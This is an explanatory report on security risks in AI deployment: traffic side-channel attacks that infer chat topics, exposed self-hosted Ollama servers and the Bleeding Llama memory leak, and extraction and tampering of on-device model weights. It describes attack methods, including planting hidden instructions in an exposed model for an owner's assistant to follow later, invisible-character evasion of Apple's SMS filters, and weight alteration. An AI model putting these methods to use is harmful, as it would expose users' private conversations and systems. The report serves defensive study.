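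Random padding hides the length of a single token well. If it adds between 1 and 36 characters, each amount equally likely, the padding has a standard deviation of about 10 characters, while an average token is only 4.5 characters long. Over a whole answer, however, the random variations largely cancel out. An answer of 400 tokens has about 1,800 characters, and the standard deviation of its total padding is only about 208. The eavesdropper can still estimate the answer's length quite well, and can also count and time the messages.

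Packet timing alone can reveal a good deal. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, recorded only the delays between packets from an OpenAI model and could tell with 94.7% accuracy which of two known questions a user had asked. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. Correctly guessed tokens arrive in bursts, so packet timing depends on how predictable the text is. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes research on an attack that uses such patterns. Its accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% depending on the speculative decoding technique, compared with 2% for random guessing.

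McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds random text to each message in a field named "obfuscation", and Microsoft copied it. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. The published scores all predate these fixes, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

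Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to be practical, although the score after padding was still 92.9%. Both can be true, because in the main test a model with a similar score, 93.4%, had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. Such a model would be of little use for searching a whole country's traffic, but it could still be useful against a small group of suspects.

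A service could remove the pattern within an answer by sending it all at once when it is finished. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait ten seconds to see any of a 500-token answer. The total time would still reveal roughly how long the answer was. That length can help an observer identify, for example, the target language of a translation, because translations into some languages usually need more tokens than others.

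### From topics to whole conversations

The large providers' fixes do not always reach people who use their models through other companies' apps. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. A medical or legal app often receives tokens from a provider in padded messages or in batches, then passes them to its users one at a time. The app's developer may not know about the attack, and popular tools for building chat pages have no padding option.

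The team measured the effect by sorting encrypted chats into ten medical or legal topics. The classifier identified the medical topic in 73% of cases when GPT-4o's answers came directly from OpenAI's API, about two tokens at a time, and in 92% when the same kind of answer reached the user through a typical web chatbot.

NetEcho, the team's attack, then tries to recover the entire conversation. The attacker first uses the app as an ordinary customer and stores thousands of questions and answers together with their traffic patterns. After recording a victim's traffic, the attacker finds the stored chats with the most similar patterns. A language model on the attacker's machine generates an answer in the style of those chats, using only words that fit the recorded lengths. Another model generates possible questions for that answer. The attacker sends these guesses to the app, keeps those whose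 traffic looks most like the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they count an attack as successful if the recovered text is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical questions all followed a similar format, and the stored questions that the attack retrieved already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning before any reconstruction. The finished attack raised this to at most 0.96. The results for answers are more impressive. For the answers DeepSeek's chatbot gave to legal questions, character-by-character similarity rose from 0.42 in the retrieved examples to 0.90 in the reconstruction.

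Each test used only 100 victim chats, and the attacker had prepared for the subject the victims were discussing. Someone who switches between recipes, a divorce and a computer fault would be harder to follow. But a medical app deals with one subject, and the team notes that a curious colleague with access to the same app could easily build the collection the attack needs.

### The same leak from a server in the building

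None of these attacks needs a distant data centre. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted interactions. They sent each of 60 prompts to every model 100 times. The prompts were split evenly across six categories, such as summarising, writing code and mathematical reasoning.

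The team reports 97.7% accuracy at identifying which model produced an answer and 76.7% at identifying the category of the prompt. In the detailed tests, accuracy at identifying the model was 95.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The strictest test of category identification used prompts that the classifier had never seen and ignored the traffic from the user to the model. Accuracy in this test was 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The test excluded the user's traffic because the length of a prompt in this collection reveals too much about its category. A typical summarising prompt was 1,388 bytes long, while a typical mathematical one was under 80.

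In each round the classifier learned from 48 prompts and was tested on 12 new ones, so the figure comes from a small variety of questions. The classifier also only had to choose among six equally common categories. A real eavesdropper would have the same trouble with rare topics as in Whisper Leak. Identifying the model can still help an attacker, who can then choose a classifier trained on that model's traffic.

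Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded 2,838 tasks carried out by small teams of AI agents, programs that use a model to work through a job in several steps. The classifier identified which of ten types of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. From a single agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. The researchers captured these packets as they passed between programs on one machine, so the traffic had a recognisable pattern even without crossing a network. The pattern comes from the way a model generates and streams its answer, so an edge server that streams in the same way will also leak this information.

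### When the length of the route matters

Distance does little to hide the pattern of message sizes and timing. A message keeps its size however far it travels, and an eavesdropper can correct for network delays. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) describes an attacker who does this by sending test requests every minute to estimate the current delay.

However, a longer route can pass more places where someone might listen. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) lists Wi-Fi access points, internet providers' routers and undersea cables that governments monitor. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is recording traffic near the user, on the Wi-Fi or at the internet provider, and a 1% chance on each of five further networks. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one eavesdropper is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁵,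 or 9.7%. An edge server inside the internet provider's network lowers it to 5%, which removes about half the risk. No edge server can remove the rest as long as the prompt has to leave the user's device.

Users can rarely find out which countries their prompts pass through. *A hop away from everywhere* (Carisimo, Barford and colleagues, 2023) analysed 231 million records of internet routes from 2016 to 2022. In the 2022 data, 80% of the 31,452 links found between routers on different continents ended in the United States. Some routes appear to jump from São Paulo to Tokyo in one step, although no undersea cable connects South America directly to Asia. Network software shows several cables as a single link, so a user who traces the route cannot see where those cables come ashore.

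Traffic that crosses several networks is also exposed to route hijacking. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach, but the protocol was not built to check whether these announcements are true. A dishonest operator can announce someone else's addresses, record the traffic that arrives and pass it on, so that users notice at most a small delay. In April 2010 China Telecom announced routes to tens of thousands of address blocks belonging to other networks, and for about 18 minutes some of those networks' traffic went through China. The announcement may have been a mistake. Many networks now check signed records of who owns which addresses, but these records do not verify the whole path. Traffic that stays inside one provider's network is much harder to divert this way.

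Using a nearby server does not protect against an eavesdropper inside the user's own telecom company. In late 2024 the US government said that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecom companies, stolen call records and intercepted some people's communications. A customer's prompt to an edge server in the same city would still have crossed the company's network.

### Why a distant cloud may be only two networks away

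A long route can cross few networks. Carisimo and colleagues describe how cloud companies, content delivery networks and exchanges where networks meet have displaced traditional long-distance carriers from the centre of the internet. Large cloud companies connect directly to many internet providers and own or lease much of their long-distance fibre. A prompt from Madrid to a data centre in Virginia may therefore cross only the user's internet provider and the cloud company's own network. If a small hosting company in the next city has no direct link to the user's provider, a prompt to its server has to pass through another carrier.

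Private cables can be tapped. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how American and British intelligence agencies collected data from the links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres. Google has since encrypted its links, but an encrypted link can still reveal the size and timing of the traffic.

An eavesdropper far from the user may also find it harder to work out whose traffic it is, because a nearby content delivery network often forwards the prompt to the AI company under the network's own internet address. Someone who taps the route after that point might recognise the pattern of an answer about money laundering without knowing who received it. An eavesdropper at the internet provider or on the café's Wi-Fi can connect the pattern to a particular customer or laptop. An edge server therefore cannot remove the most revealing part of the route,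 which is the part closest to the user.

### Longer routes that hide the sender

A virtual private network (VPN) lengthens the route by sending all of a user's traffic through another company's server, so anyone watching the café's Wi-Fi sees only a connection to the VPN. Microsoft recommends using one as extra protection against Whisper Leak. But *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* notes that patterns in traffic sent through a VPN, or through the anonymity network Tor, can still reveal which website someone visited. The VPN company can also observe the traffic, and it knows both who the user is and which service they are contacting.

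*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for running models on computers that universities, companies and individuals contribute. The system is designed to prevent the owner of the computer that answers a prompt from learning who sent it. The user's software encrypts the prompt, splits both the encrypted text and its key into fragments, and sends each fragment along a different path through three other users' computers. The computer with the model can recover the prompt once it has enough fragments, but it sees only the addresses of the last relays. The answer returns in fragments along the same paths. A prompt that uses four paths passes through 12 relays.

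Fang and colleagues simulated a network of 10,000 computers, 5% of them malicious. On a scale where 1 means perfect anonymity, PlanetServe scored 0.965, compared with 0.954 for the method that Tor uses. They tested a prototype in a public cloud with artificial delays because they had no access to a large set of independent computers around the world.

Fang and colleagues' threat model covers dishonest participants but not someone who watches the user's own connection. That eavesdropper would see fragments travel between the user and several strangers' computers, and the fragments' sizes and timing might still reveal something about the conversation. Fang and colleagues do not test this. PlanetServe also does not hide the prompt from whoever runs the model, unless the user chooses a computer with special protected hardware. This kind of longer route is useful to someone who wants to stay anonymous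 but doesn't mind a stranger reading the question. An edge server on the office network has nearly the opposite effect, because few outsiders can see the traffic but the server's operator usually knows who is asking.

### An edge server or the user's own device

| Who might record the pattern | Distant cloud | Edge server at the internet provider | Server in the same building | Model on the device |
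|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the local network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The internet provider, or someone who has hacked it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Long-distance carriers and cable tappers | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |

When the AI runs on a server in the building, an employee's traffic passes through an internet provider only if they connect from elsewhere, such as home or a hotel. The most likely eavesdropper on site may be a colleague, who can collect training data for a classifier by using the same assistant. The server's administrator could usually read the prompts directly and would not need a side channel.

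A small server may also leak more than a large cloud service. OpenAI added padding for every user of its chatbot, whereas an organisation that hosts its own model has to find out about the problem and change its own software. Zhang and colleagues also tested a self-hosted model, running the open-weight Qwen3-32B on vLLM, a common program for serving models. They had added padding to vLLM, but the chat page in front of it did not pass the padding on, and their classifier still identified the right medical topic in 92% of cases. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which forwards requests to other companies' models, offers one remedy by padding every streamed answer. However, the customer then has to send its prompts through Cloudflare, which lengthens the route and lets another company handle them.

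A model that runs on the user's own phone or laptop produces no network traffic as long as the software stays offline. This is a stronger protection than any of the defences that McDonald and Bar Or tested, and it works against every passive observer. But an assistant that sends difficult questions to the cloud produces the usual traffic pattern for those questions, and one that searches the web produces traffic to the sites it visits, such as medical websites when the user asks about a lump under their skin. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which encrypted traffic from AI-driven browsing revealed what kind of person the user was.

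## Self-hosted Ollama servers left open to the internet

A model server in the user's own building keeps prompts away from most eavesdroppers, but only if outsiders cannot connect to it. Since 2025, internet scans have found thousands of privately run model servers that anyone could use without a password. Most of the scans looked for Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the owner's machine.

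### One setting

Ollama runs a server on the owner's computer. Other programs, such as a chat app or a coding assistant, send prompts to it through its API. According to Ollama's documentation, the server normally accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. The API does not require a login, which is reasonable as long as nobody else can connect.

An owner who wants to use the model from a second computer can change the OLLAMA_HOST setting to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server accept connections on all of the machine's network addresses. At home, this often exposes the model only to the household, because most routers block connections from outside. A rented server usually has a public internet address, so the same change lets anyone on the internet connect unless a firewall blocks them. Other software can also expose Ollama without the owner changing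 the setting. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that Nvidia's NemoClaw automatically exposed it to the network on some Windows machines.

A stranger who connects can ask the models questions at the owner's expense, and can also delete, add or copy models. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the blogger insecurestack describes deleting a model from a private test server without a password. The API also lets visitors download new models onto the machine and create versions of models with their own instructions. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) adds that outsiders can copy a model that a company has spent months adapting.

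Users have asked for a built-in password since October 2023. A volunteer wrote working code for one in 2024, but Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested putting a proxy, a separate program that checks passwords, in front of the server. LeakIX, a company that scans for exposed systems, calls this negligence. It compares Ollama with the database program MongoDB, whose old default settings let anyone connect. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. The comparison is a little unfair, because Ollama is closed to outside connections until its owner changes a setting. But Ollama doesn't warn owners when they change it, and adding a warning would be easy.

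### Ten months of scanning

The longest study of these servers, *Silent Brothers*, appeared in January 2026. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked on it with Censys, a company that continually scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded which hosts ran a reachable copy of Ollama and which models and abilities each one listed. They made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

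Most of these hosts were not online for long. About 63,000, or 36%, appeared exactly once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of observations. These 23,000 would matter most to an attacker, because a machine that soon goes offline is of little use. Some of the others may be the same machine counted repeatedly, since many home internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses.

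### Models that can use tools

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software to do things such as open files or run code. SentinelLABS considers this the most severe risk it found. An intruder can get only text from a model without tools, but a model connected to a company's documents could summarise them for the intruder, and one allowed to run code could change them.

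The 48% figure probably overstates how many hosts were dangerous in this way, because it counts hosts with a model that could use tools, and many of them may have had no tools connected. In tool calling, the model outputs a request such as "open this file", and a separate program carries it out. When a stranger sends the prompt, the request normally goes back to the stranger's computer, which has no access to the company's files. A more plausible danger is that a stranger adds hidden instructions to the model, and the owner's assistant, which does have access to the files, later follows them.

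*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes servers where the tools clearly were connected. Marr, who wrote it and works for the security company Intruder, also examined Flowise, a program for building AI agents. Of more than 2,650 Flowise servers on the internet, 92 let visitors see how the owner's agents worked. One listed saved logins for other services. It hid the passwords, but an attacker might still have been able to use the logins through the agent. Another offered tools for writing files and running code.

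### What strangers did with open servers

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, studied attackers using a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable system. Their decoy imitated Ollama in four places on cloud and university networks, and in 84 days it recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs looking for Ollama servers and listing their models. Some visitors tried to run their own code, install cryptocurrency miners or overload the machine. The decoy had no model behind it, so anyone who wanted real answers probably left quickly, and the study may understate how often strangers use other people's models.

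Many probes send only a trivial prompt. In the data behind GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, the most common prompts were "hi", sent 32,716 times, and a question about how many states the United States has, sent 27,778 times. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, thinks the sender wanted to find out which model was running without setting off an alarm. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in honeypot logs and suspects that the senders mainly want free use of a model.

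On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of them (54.8%). Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that 3,091 had entries that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own internet address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. The true share could be higher, because a visitor who only asked questions would leave nothing in the list, but some of the servers may have been honeypots.

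Owners often cannot find out what the strangers did. Ollama does not log requests by default, according to LeakIX, and no company monitors these servers for misuse the way it would monitor its own chatbot.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from one to about 300,000, and the main ones measure quite different things. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) covers a single day. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and the academic survey *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* uses a similar one called FOFA.

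| Source | Date | What it counted | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | April 2025 | Ollama servers listed by FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | One day's scan | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely honeypots |
| SentinelLABS | Published January 2026 | Every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
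| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers open without a password | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan | over 25,000 |
| Rapid7, as reported by Cornelißen | November 2026 | Open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

The SentinelLABS total includes machines that were online only briefly, so its count of 23,000 persistent hosts is a better comparison for LeakIX's 12,269. The SentinelLABS count of persistent hosts is less than twice the LeakIX figure.

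The Shodan figures suggest that the number of exposed servers rose 22-fold in seven months. Most of this rise may reflect Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. Cisco found 1,139 hosts through Shodan in the same month that Censys found 21,100, so the early Shodan figure was far too low. The blogger insecurestack thinks better recognition explains only part of the rise.

Honeypots inflate some of the counts. More than half of the hosts in Censys's first count were on one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the hosts on that network ran 49 or more services, which hardly any real owner would do on one machine. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which roughly halved its count.

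Researchers also disagree about what makes a server open. Censys sent two simple questions to its 10,600 remaining servers, and about 1,500 (14%) responded to at least one. Marr sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that listed a model, and 1,652 (31%) responded. Marr found these servers through web addresses beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm", so the sample leaves out servers whose addresses lack such words.

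The other 69% may also have been unprotected. A server that gives a stranger its list of models has already handled one request without a password. It may have failed to answer "Hello" because the model was too slow or did not fit in memory. Marr describes the 31% as a rise from the 18% that Cisco found in 2025, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

The count of one comes from Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*. IPv6 is the newer system of internet addresses. A scanner can try all of the about 4.3 billion addresses in the older system, IPv4, but IPv6 has 2¹²⁸, so researchers have to guess where devices might be. The paper reports finding 281.9 million devices in 73 countries and regions, but these were mainly routers and gateways, which rarely run language models. Xie and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence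 that exposure is rare. Scans of IPv4 alone will miss any server reachable only through IPv6.

### "Local" servers in commercial clouds

Many of these machines are at cloud and hosting companies rather than in homes or offices. SentinelLABS traced 32% of its hosts to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and residential networks. It could not trace 16%, and the rest included many at smaller hosting companies. In LeakIX's count, four companies that rent out servers (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo) hosted 4,097 of the 12,269 servers, or one third.

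The owner of such a server still has to trust the hosting company with the prompts. Some of the servers also pass prompts on to the big AI companies. Marr found 518 well-known commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An employee who used one through the office server might have thought the prompt stayed there. A stranger who found the server could use a model that someone else was paying for.

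The blogger insecurestack puts much of the responsibility on hosting companies, which advertise rented servers for AI with tutorials and one-click installation but say little about security. These companies could help by closing Ollama's usual port until the customer asks for it, or by scanning their own networks and warning the owners of open servers. Closing the usual port would not protect every server, because Censys found more than a quarter of them on other ports. When the server is a computer in someone's home, it is often hard to find out whom to warn.

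### Bleeding Llama

On 2 May 2026 the security company Cyera described a flaw that let outsiders read an Ollama server's memory. Cyera calls it *Bleeding Llama*, and it is listed as CVE-2026-7482 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

The flaw was in the code that converts a model file to a different numerical precision. Each file includes a count of the numbers it contains, and Ollama did not check that the count was correct. If a file contained 1,000 numbers but its count was a million, the program read the 1,000 and then kept reading whatever was next to them in the computer's memory. It saved all of this in the new model, which the attacker could then have the server send elsewhere.

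Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports that the stolen memory could include users' prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and environment variables (settings in which programmers often keep passwords and API keys). If a programmer had connected a coding assistant to Ollama, the memory might also contain source code and the results of commands. DeepSeek's open database exposed chats that the company had stored in a log, but an Ollama server could leak chats even if it kept no log, because they have to be in memory while the model works on them.

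Cyera says about 300,000 servers were reachable from the internet, but does not explain how it got this number. No other count of Ollama servers alone is that high. Shodan listed just over 25,000 in April, so the number reachable on any one day was probably in the tens of thousands. Ollama does not accept outside connections by default, according to its documentation and the entry for the flaw published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, although Cyera says it does. INCIBE adds that the open setting is widespread. An ordinary laptop with the default setting was therefore safe from strangers on the internet. An office server open only to staff was also out of their reach, but any employee could have used the flaw to read colleagues' prompts.

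### How quickly owners update

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February, and Ollama sent back a proposed fix on 25 February. The flaw did not appear in the public catalogue until 1 May, partly because the organisation Cyera first asked for a catalogue number had not provided one after almost two months. Cyera had warned Ollama that owners would not realise an update was urgent unless the company labelled it as a security fix. For 65 days after Ollama proposed the fix, most owners had no public warning that the update was urgent.

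No one seems to have published a count of how many exposed servers then received the fix. Older evidence suggests that many owners are slow to install updates. When LeakIX scanned in February 2026, about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it found, or 8%, still had a flaw from 2024 that lets an attacker take over the software's whole environment. Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet*, which predates Bleeding Llama, examined the versions on 4,400 servers and found that only about 7% had the latest release, while 13% had the same old version, 0.5.7. These version figures are imperfect evidence, because a server one version behind may be safe and honeypots sometimes imitate old software.

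If a tenth of the owners who had not yet installed a fix did so each week, the unpatched share after *n* weeks would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 43% after eight weeks and less than half a percent after a year. Hardly any server would still have had a 2024 flaw in February 2026. Yet 8% did, which suggests that some owners never update at all, perhaps because they have forgotten that the server exists.

One reason for the delay is that Ollama doesn't update itself on Linux, which most rented servers use. According to its documentation, the owner has to run the installation again, whereas on Windows and Mac computers the program downloads updates automatically. Microsoft's fix for Entra ID, by contrast, reached every customer within three days.

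One advantage of a self-hosted server is that it can refuse outside connections, while a central service has to accept them from the whole internet. An Ollama server that accepted connections only from its own machine was not exposed to Bleeding Llama, even if its owner never installed the fix. However, Mondoo's *Three Ollama CVEs* points out that this setting gave no protection against two other flaws in the Windows program that fetches Ollama's updates, which researchers disclosed at about the same time.

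### Models and updates from a few sources

CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, published the two updater flaws on 29 April. A software company normally signs its updates so that a computer can reject a forgery. Ollama's Windows version had a signature check, but it approved every file. The other flaw let an attacker choose where to save the file, including the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, the Mac version checked signatures properly, and the Windows flaws were still unpatched when the article was published.

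To use these flaws, an attacker had to control the reply to an update request, for instance by running a malicious Wi-Fi network. Someone who broke into Ollama's update service might have reached Windows users everywhere. Automatic updates would have spread the fix for Bleeding Llama much faster than Linux owners could install it by hand, but they also create a shared channel that could deliver malicious software to thousands of separate machines.

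The models come from a few sources. Ollama normally downloads them from its own online library, and the three most common families on the hosts SentinelLABS observed were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. One compressed format, Q4_K_M, was present on 48% of hosts. If someone found a way to attack models through that format, nearly half of the hosts could be vulnerable at once, even though they belong to thousands of unrelated people.

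Owners still depend less on these suppliers than cloud chatbot users do. A downloaded model keeps working if Ollama's website goes down or the model's developer withdraws it. Ollama also sells access to larger models that run in its own cloud, and prompts to those models leave the owner's machine. The company says it does not store these prompts, and owners who do not want to rely on that promise can switch off the cloud features.

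### How many servers are safe?

Scans detect open Ollama servers but miss most of the properly secured ones. A copy of Ollama that accepts connections only from its own laptop is invisible from outside, as is one behind a properly configured firewall. This makes it impossible to calculate the share of self-hosters who leave their servers open. For example, 20,000 open servers would mean that one in ten self-hosters had made a mistake if 200,000 people ran Ollama, but only one in a hundred if two million did.

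The same difficulty affects a scan by the company Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI services. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that only 2% of them had a login gate. A service behind a good login page may not reveal that it has anything to do with AI, and a service that only staff can reach would not appear in the scan at all, so the 2% figure does not show how many people who run AI services set a password.

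Download figures do not show how many computers run Ollama. Cyera reports more than 100 million downloads from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software, but one company's automated systems can download the same package thousands of times. Ollama could probably estimate its Windows and Mac users from the computers that check for updates. The Linux servers that make up much of the problem would be harder to count, because their owners update Ollama by hand or not at all.

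## Model weights stored on phones and edge devices

Most models on the exposed Ollama servers are open-weight, so a stranger who copies one usually gets only what the developer had already published. But many phones, cameras and cars contain models whose weights the developer never meant to publish, and everyone who buys such a device gets a copy of the model.

A cloud model's customers normally see only its answers, and the weights stay in the data centre unless an insider or a hacker takes them. An on-device model's weights are in a file on the device, where the device's owner can look for them. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026) describes one that is easy to find, a file called weights.bin that Chrome downloads to run the small Gemini Nano model. The file is about 4 gigabytes, and some users were annoyed when Chrome began downloading it automatically in spring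 2026.

Someone who has a model's weights can do three kinds of harm. They can use or sell the model without permission. They can study it to find inputs that fool it, then use those inputs against other people's devices. Or they can alter the weights so that the model misbehaves, though this affects other people only if they use or depend on a device that runs the altered model.

### Apple's on-device models

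Apple's devices run hundreds of small models in the background, for example to sort text messages or predict when a battery should finish charging. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 files that contain such models or parts of them. More than half came from system software that anyone can download. The rest came from an iPhone X and from a simulated iPhone, which the team had jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions. The total includes many duplicates because Apple uses the same files in several products.

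The team found readable weights in 368 files, about a third of the total. For compiled models, its software sampled the stored data and checked whether it looked like ordinary numbers. In 43 of the 281 blocks of weights that passed, the sample contained a single repeated value, which is weak evidence that the weights were readable. Those 43 blocks made up just over half of the readable data by size. But the check could also miss readable weights in compressed formats, so the team considers 368 a minimum.

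Ordinary desktop tools cannot open Apple's compiled models, so the team wrote software to convert them into models that run on a desktop computer. This worked for 155 of the 855 models the team tried. Most of the others used a different internal format.

With the models on its own machines, the team could test as many inputs as it liked without Apple noticing. One model sorts English text messages in India into promotional messages and transactional ones, such as a bank's payment notices. It classified all 20 test messages correctly, but misclassified 13 of them after the team inserted invisible characters between the letters. Copies of the model from the iPhone software, the iPad software and the virtual phone all made the same mistakes.

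The sample was only twenty messages, so even if they were typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. A fraudster may not need invisible characters anyway, because Apple's filters labelled eight or nine of ten handwritten phishing messages as transactional without them. The filters seem to detect advertising rather than fraud. The team recorded only the labels and did not test whether the messages would reach a user's inbox.

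The team also altered a model on the virtual phone. The model decides whether to group events or show the most recent one, and its weights fill only 208 bytes. Changing 16 of those bytes switched its answer from grouping to the most recent event for seven of eight test inputs, and left it evenly split on the eighth. The code the team inspected did not check the weights before using them.

Apple protects these files differently, by keeping the iPhone's system software in a sealed, read-only part of storage and verifying the seal when the phone starts. The team could change the weights only because it had jailbroken the phone, and a restart restored the originals. An attacker who controlled the startup process might be able to make the change permanent. The team did not see any iPhone feature act on the altered predictions.

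Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, one about a model that crashes the app that loads it and two about leaks of internal names. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none crossed a security boundary. The team did not report the missing check on the weights, since exploiting it requires deep control of the phone. That seems reasonable, because someone with such control could probably read the owner's messages, and would gain little by changing how the phone groups events. Tampering is a more serious threat to an unattended street camera, where an attacker's whole aim might be to make the model overlook someone.

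### What the weights add

An attacker can fool a text filter with invisible characters without seeing its weights. A fraudster could test them by sending messages to their own phone. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to an input will move the answer furthest. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study of 244 models in a common mobile format. Researchers converted 92.6% of them into a form that allows this calculation, and their attacks succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that didn't use it.

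The attacker also has to get the input to the victim's model. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious obstacle because users normally control what their phones process. For example, an attacker cannot easily alter a photograph that someone takes of their own skin. Exceptions include spam filters, which process messages written by strangers, and cameras in public places, which anyone can walk past wearing a specially designed pattern.

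Apple's readable files continue a long history of weak protection. *NeuroDeX* (2025) summarises a 2021 study of Android apps, which found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models. Researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did. These figures imply that about 80% of the apps were open to extraction. A 2024 study covered in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app files recovered about 49% of models. More advanced methods, such as reading a model from memory or inferring it from side channels, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

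### One copy is enough

Storing a model on many devices increases the risk from a single break-in, because each device holds all the weights and a thief who takes one copy can duplicate it without limit. Users' records are different, since spreading them over many sites limits the damage from a single break-in.

Suppose each of *n* copies of the weights has an independent probability *p* of being extracted. The chance that none is extracted is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is extracted is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

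| Number of copies | One-in-a-million chance per copy | One-in-100-million chance per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

If a million devices each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk of having the model weights extracted, there is a 63% chance that at least one will leak them. To bring that down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the risk per device by a factor of about 100.

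The copies are unlikely to be independent. An attacker can buy a phone and spend months working on it in a laboratory, and a method that works on that phone will probably work on every other phone of the same type. The number of phones therefore matters less than whether one skilled person wants the model. An attacker who wants the Apple models in downloadable system software does not need a phone.

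The formula fits better when the owner controls who receives the devices but loses some by chance. If an army flies 1,000 drones and each has a 1% chance of falling into enemy hands, the enemy will almost certainly get at least one.

A cloud provider also keeps many copies of its weights, because it runs a popular model on many groups of chips at once. But the provider controls the building and who enters it, so it can make *p* much smaller. Its main danger is a single failure that exposes every copy, such as a stolen administrator password.

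A developer could give each device a slightly different model, so that an input designed to fool one is less likely to fool the rest. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VeilNN, a system that does this by adding and rearranging parts of the network and slightly changing its weights. VeilNN reduced the success of such attacks on other devices by 49% on average and by up to 81%. It doesn't prevent theft, because each variant is still a working model.

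### Encryption, split models and watermarks

In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) ask designers to specify the attacker they have in mind, because a defence that stops a malicious app may do nothing against an attacker with a laboratory. The team, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, describes four levels of access: only sending inputs and seeing answers, controlling the device's software, holding the device and measuring its electricity use, and opening the chip in a laboratory.

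The simplest defence is to encrypt the stored file, which protects the weights if a thief copies the storage without the key. But the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the device's software may then be able to read them from memory. This helps explain why so many of the protected Android models in the 2021 study could still be extracted.

Designers can keep the decrypted weights in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip meant to be unreadable even to the device's owner. Its protected memory is usually too small for a whole model, so most designs protect only some layers and run the others in ordinary memory. Splitting models is the most common approach in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, accounting for 15 of its 44 defence papers. One system, T-Slices, cuts layers into small pieces and decrypts them in turn inside the protected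 memory. This does not reduce accuracy, but computation inside protected memory often cannot use the device's fast AI chip.

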